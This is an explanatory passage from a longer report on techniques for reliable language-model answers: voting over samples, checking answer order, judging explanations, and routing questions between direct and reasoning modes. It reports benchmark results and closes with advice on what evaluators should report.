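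Instructions can also change how readable an explanation is without changing the answer. 新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's guides, explains that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry abbreviations from its reasoning into the final reply after a long task. OpenAI's suggested instruction tells the model to write for a reader new to the work, without copying or closely paraphrasing its reasoning. This should make the explanation easier to read, but may also reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

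### Testing the newest models

The two main experiments here, on PrOntoQA and in *Broken Chains*, don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The trend in older models suggests that "think step by step" will rarely improve these three models' accuracy by much while built-in reasoning is on.

The instruction can still matter when developers turn reasoning off, as it did for GPT-5.2. It may have less effect on a model such as Qwen4-Max, which often reasons in its visible reply anyway.

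Researchers can't set GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort to "none", so they can't easily measure how much it gains from reasoning. They can still measure the effect of an instruction by asking the same questions with no instruction, "answer directly", "think step by step" and "be concise" at each effort level. For each response, they would record accuracy and the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports. If "answer directly" lowered both, reduced hidden reasoning would be a likely cause of the lower accuracy. If accuracy fell but the token count stayed the same, researchers would need to look for another cause, starting with the format of the answers.

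Each test should also begin in a new conversation. Starting with GPT-6.2, editing an earlier message makes OpenAI's system discard the model's previous reasoning, which 新浪科技 warns can lower answer quality. A researcher who changed the system instruction halfway through a conversation could mistake that drop in quality for an effect of the new wording.

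## Tests of procedures for getting reliable answers

Developers can guard against errors from a single run or instruction by taking a vote among several replies, comparing answers given in different orders, or checking the explanation. They can also choose for each question whether the model should reason.

### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a procedure with three steps:

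1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample several replies instead of using greedy decoding.
3. Return the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. A much weaker model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of five independent samples, and its wrong samples all give the same wrong answer. The right answer then needs at least three votes:

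- Three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- Four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- Five right: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

These add up to 68%, so the vote is more reliable than a single sample. If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 32%, and voting lowers accuracy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can still help a model that is usually wrong if its wrong answers differ from each other. In the 40% case, if no two wrong samples match, two right ones are enough to win, and the vote is right at least 66% of the time. Wrong answers are more likely to differ when the answer can be any number than when the model picks from a few options.

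#### Why shared errors shrink the benefit

The 68% figure assumes that the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. A model with 60% average accuracy could instead get 60% of the questions right every time and the other 40% wrong every time. Voting would then leave its accuracy at 60%, because all the votes on that 40% would be wrong.

Most models fall somewhere in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* samples are worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

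effective votes = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

If the correlation between samples is 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, and adding more can't raise that above about 3.3. Giving each sample a different strategy, such as working backwards, didn't solve this problem on competition mathematics, although it seems like an obvious way to reduce the correlation.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, using at least 64 samples per question from two small models.

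| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, vote of 64 | Questions where voting lowered the chance of a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, so the gains per question must have been larger than the losses. If a model is right in 10% of its samples and usually gives the same wrong answer, a large vote will almost always be wrong. That question counts as harmed, although accuracy on it falls by only about 10 points. The last column is therefore less worrying than it looks if the goal is to get as many right answers as possible.

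Built-in reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

Reasoning also left fewer errors for voting to correct. The average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for models that reasoned, compared with 3.5 for models that didn't. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than an ordinary vote.

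Even when most of a model's samples agree, their answer can be wrong. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a model's samples mostly agreed in 77% of its results on GPQA Diamond, and that 48% of those results were wrong. Althoubi identifies the model as GPT-4.1 and notes that people on a graduate course submitted the runs without recording the exact model version, so the 48% is only a rough figure.

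Voting can correct occasional errors, but not errors that the model makes in most samples. It compares only the final answers, so the winning answer can come with faulty reasoning. Five samples use about five times as many output tokens as one, although the model can generate them in parallel.

### Asking in both orders

Changing whether a model gives its answer before or after its reasoning might expose a mistake that it would repeat under a single prompt. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) tested this on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, with four sets of multiple-choice questions.

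When Claude was asked whether Nigeria had won a Nobel Prize and answered before reasoning, it chose "no", then explained that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka had won the prize for literature in 1986. It chose "yes" when it reasoned first. Claude did better answering first on a question about when to watch out for vampires. It replied that vampires aren't real, whereas when it reasoned first, it went through the folklore and advised watching out at night.

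The two orders gave the same answer to between 66% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Claude agreed with itself on 88.4% of the MMLU questions. For every 1,000 questions, its results work out to roughly:

| | Reasoning-first answer right | Reasoning-first answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both orders agree | 804 | 80 |
| The orders disagree | 56 | 60 |

Disagreement between the two orders was a useful warning, because Claude's reasoning-first answer was wrong about half the time when they disagreed and 9% of the time when they agreed. But 80 of the 140 errors occurred when the orders agreed. Some of the disagreements may also have been unrelated to order, since two samples from the same prompt can differ.

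Xie then showed the model both replies and asked it to review their logic and give a final answer. Average accuracy was about 77%, compared with 75.5% for reasoning first alone. A vote among the answer-first reply, the reasoning-first reply and a reply to the plain question did equally well. Both methods take three model calls, so these results show no advantage for reviewing over voting. When all three prompts produced the same wrong answer, the model almost always kept that answer after the review.

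Agreement can simply reflect a bias, as when LLaVA nearly always picked the first image in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The check is also a weaker test for a model with built-in reasoning, because the model can reason before it answers in either order.

### Checking whether the explanation supports the answer

A third procedure uses Ovalle and colleagues' test for mismatches between an explanation and its answer. A judge model reads the explanation without seeing the final answer, then picks an answer itself. If the two answers differ, the system flags the reply for a person to review or asks the question again.

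Hiding the answer matters because a judge may copy it instead of following the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read correct working that ended with a wrong answer. The model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials. When the working had no final answer, the model got the right answer 58% of the time.

This check can catch replies like GPT-4's about the Bruce story, but it misses the many wrong answers whose explanations support them. It can also reject right answers when the judge misreads the explanation.

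A reply can also have a right answer and a wrong explanation. To detect this, the judge has to assess the reasoning itself. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that the explanation was wrong. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model to decide whether the reply had a right answer and wrong reasoning. They ran similar tests with other combinations of right and wrong answers and reasoning.

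The table converts their chance-corrected scores into the share of replies that the models judged as intended. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the model had to write | Judged as intended |
| --- | --- |
| Right answer, right explanation | 83% |
| Wrong answer, wrong explanation | About 90% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 79% |
| Right answer, incomplete explanation | 46% |

The models seemed fairly good at spotting wrong explanations, but their judgments of incomplete ones were no better than guesses. The models also varied widely. GPT-4o identified all of its deliberately wrong explanations as wrong, while GPT-5 identified slightly under half.

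These scores may not reflect how well the models detect errors. The intended verdict was always "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would score well even if it detected no errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from real agreement. A low score could also mean that the model failed to write a wrong explanation. And accidental mistakes may be harder for a model to detect than deliberate ones, because it may repeat the same error when it checks.

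Mancoridis and Hitzig use "self-consistency" to mean agreement between a model's writing and its later judgment, not voting. Models that agreed with themselves more were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. This evidence is limited because it comes from only ten models, and it doesn't show that agreement causes mistakes. Within a single model, greater agreement on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes on that concept. Still, a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

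#### Repairing the reasoning

A system can also check reasoning before it is complete. In *CoT²-Meta*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model score several partial chains of thought. A controller then used the scores to decide whether to continue, drop or repair each chain, stop and give an answer, or decline to answer.

Ma and colleagues set the same limit on computation for this method and its competitors, and used Claude 4.5 for the main tests. This method averaged 79.3% accuracy over 15 benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for choosing among 16 samples and 76.3% for the best competing search method. The shared limit makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from checking the reasoning. Removing the search over alternative chains lowered accuracy more than removing any other component.

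The starting scores are also suspiciously low. With ordinary chain of thought, Claude 4.5 solved only 60.5% of the HumanEval programming problems, while the 7-billion-parameter coding model that Ghoshal and colleagues tested solved 83.5%. The prompts or scoring may have lowered Claude's score, which would leave more room for improvement.

### Choosing when to reason

Orca 2's developers wanted the model to learn which strategy suited each task. A router makes a similar choice from outside the model, deciding whether the model answers each question directly or uses its built-in reasoning. Sin and colleagues describe training a router by comparing a model's accuracy and token use in both modes. The router then predicts how much each new question would benefit from reasoning, and turns reasoning on only when the predicted benefit is large enough.

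Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, built a router that needs no training:

1. Ask the model the question twice with built-in reasoning off.
2. If the two answers match, accept that answer.
3. If they differ, turn reasoning on, and allow more reasoning tokens when the model was less certain in its first replies.

The table gives accuracy in percent. OlympiadBench is a set of very difficult competition problems. The last column is the reduction in built-in reasoning tokens compared with always reasoning.

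| Model and benchmark | Never reason | Always reason | DART | Reasoning tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.6 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, OlympiadBench | 49.8 | 71.5 | 69.8 | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B, OlympiadBench | 50.5 | 54.0 | 58.5 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MATH-500 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 92.6 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OlympiadBench | 63.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 32% |

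For Qwen3-8B, the differences in accuracy between DART and always reasoning could be due to chance, so the clearer benefit is that DART uses fewer tokens. The last column leaves out the two initial replies. With those included, DART saved 35% of tokens on MATH-500 but only 9% on OlympiadBench. DART also did better than a vote of seven replies with reasoning off, which scored 84.8% on MATH-500 and used about twice as many tokens as always reasoning.

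The OlympiadBench results for Qwen3-32B are doubtful because, with reasoning on, the model scored 17.5 points lower than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The paper also reports gains of up to 22.5 points on programming problems, but for those problems DART compared the first two programs by running them on the benchmark's own tests, which ordinary users wouldn't have.

DART turns reasoning on when the model's direct answers to a question vary. If the model gives the same wrong answer twice, DART accepts it without turning reasoning on.

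#### Easy and hard questions

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a different router, which classifies each question as simple or complex. The table averages results for the Qwen3 models. A perfect router would use reasoning on all the hard questions and none of the easy ones.

| Method | Accuracy, easy questions | Reasoning tokens, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
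| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always reason | 97.0% | 1,544 | 45.9% |
| Never reason | 94.5% | 0 | 13.7% |
| Router | 95.9% | 876 | 41.7% |
| Perfect router | 94.5% | 0 | 45.9% |

The router cut reasoning on easy questions by 43%, but it lost 4.2 points on hard ones because it sent some of them to direct answers. Ordinary questions may be harder to sort, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose clear cases of both kinds. They kept a generated easy question only if a model answered it correctly all eight times, and they chose hard reasoning tasks on which a small model with reasoning clearly beat a large one without it.

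Some developers instead train a model to adjust how much it reasons. One method, AdaptThink, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on easy questions by 82%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on easy questions and rose by 1.8 on hard ones. In the other five tests of methods for shortening reasoning, accuracy on hard questions fell, by as much as 13.1 points. Outside mathematics, AdaptThink cut reasoning by only 37%.

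Letting a model reason less can reduce its accuracy. In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026), a small DeepSeek model used short reasoning when its confidence passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 increased the number of MATH-500 questions answered with short reasoning from 62 to 155 out of 500, and overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.2%.

A sentence in the prompt can also save tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues found that telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink shortened their reasoning on easy questions by 23% without lowering accuracy. Accuracy on hard questions fell by 1.1 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" lengthened reasoning on easy questions by 10% and didn't improve accuracy.

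The methods compared in these routing results used different numbers of tokens. A test with equal token totals would let the router use the tokens it saved, for example on extra samples for the hardest questions.

### What evaluators should report

A failed test shows that a model failed under particular conditions. To help readers judge whether it could have succeeded under others, evaluators should report:

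- the exact wording of the system instruction, the question and any solved examples
- whether the explanation came before or after the answer, including the order of fields in structured output
- the reasoning setting, the output limit and the share of replies that reached the limit
- the number of samples, the sampling settings and how the evaluator combined the answers
- how the evaluator obtained direct answers, and how many of them contained reasoning
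- the share of replies in which the scoring program could find an answer

Output limits can make reasoning look much less useful than it is. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a game where teams have to deal with a changing bomb. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with reasoning off, 30.6% with at most 4,096 reasoning tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Reasoning therefore added about 10 percentage points with the limit and about 39 without it.

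Scores can also depend on how a test prevents reasoning. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared turning built-in reasoning off with leaving it on but supplying an empty thought. Both methods stopped the model from writing any reasoning, but for several models, including Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty thought. Describing a test only as "without reasoning" is therefore too vague.

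Evaluators should also check that the setting for switching reasoning on or off works. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna tried to use such a setting through a hosted service, but the service accepted it without applying it. Comparing token counts with reasoning switched on and off could reveal this problem.

Reporting only the result of a vote can hide partial ability. If 25 of 64 samples are right and the other 39 share one wrong answer, the vote gives the wrong answer, even though the model is right 39% of the time. But on a four-option question, random guessing would produce about 16 right answers in 64 samples, so a few right answers wouldn't show that the model can solve the problem.

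Before concluding that a model can't do a task, an evaluator should let it reason before answering, allow enough tokens for it to finish, and read some of the failed replies for format errors. Every condition should use the same questions and the same number of samples. Retesting only the failures can raise the score through lucky guesses but can't lower it, because the questions the model got right aren't asked again. If the evaluator hasn't decided how to obtain direct answers, the split pilot that Ariel and colleagues proposed covers both methods.
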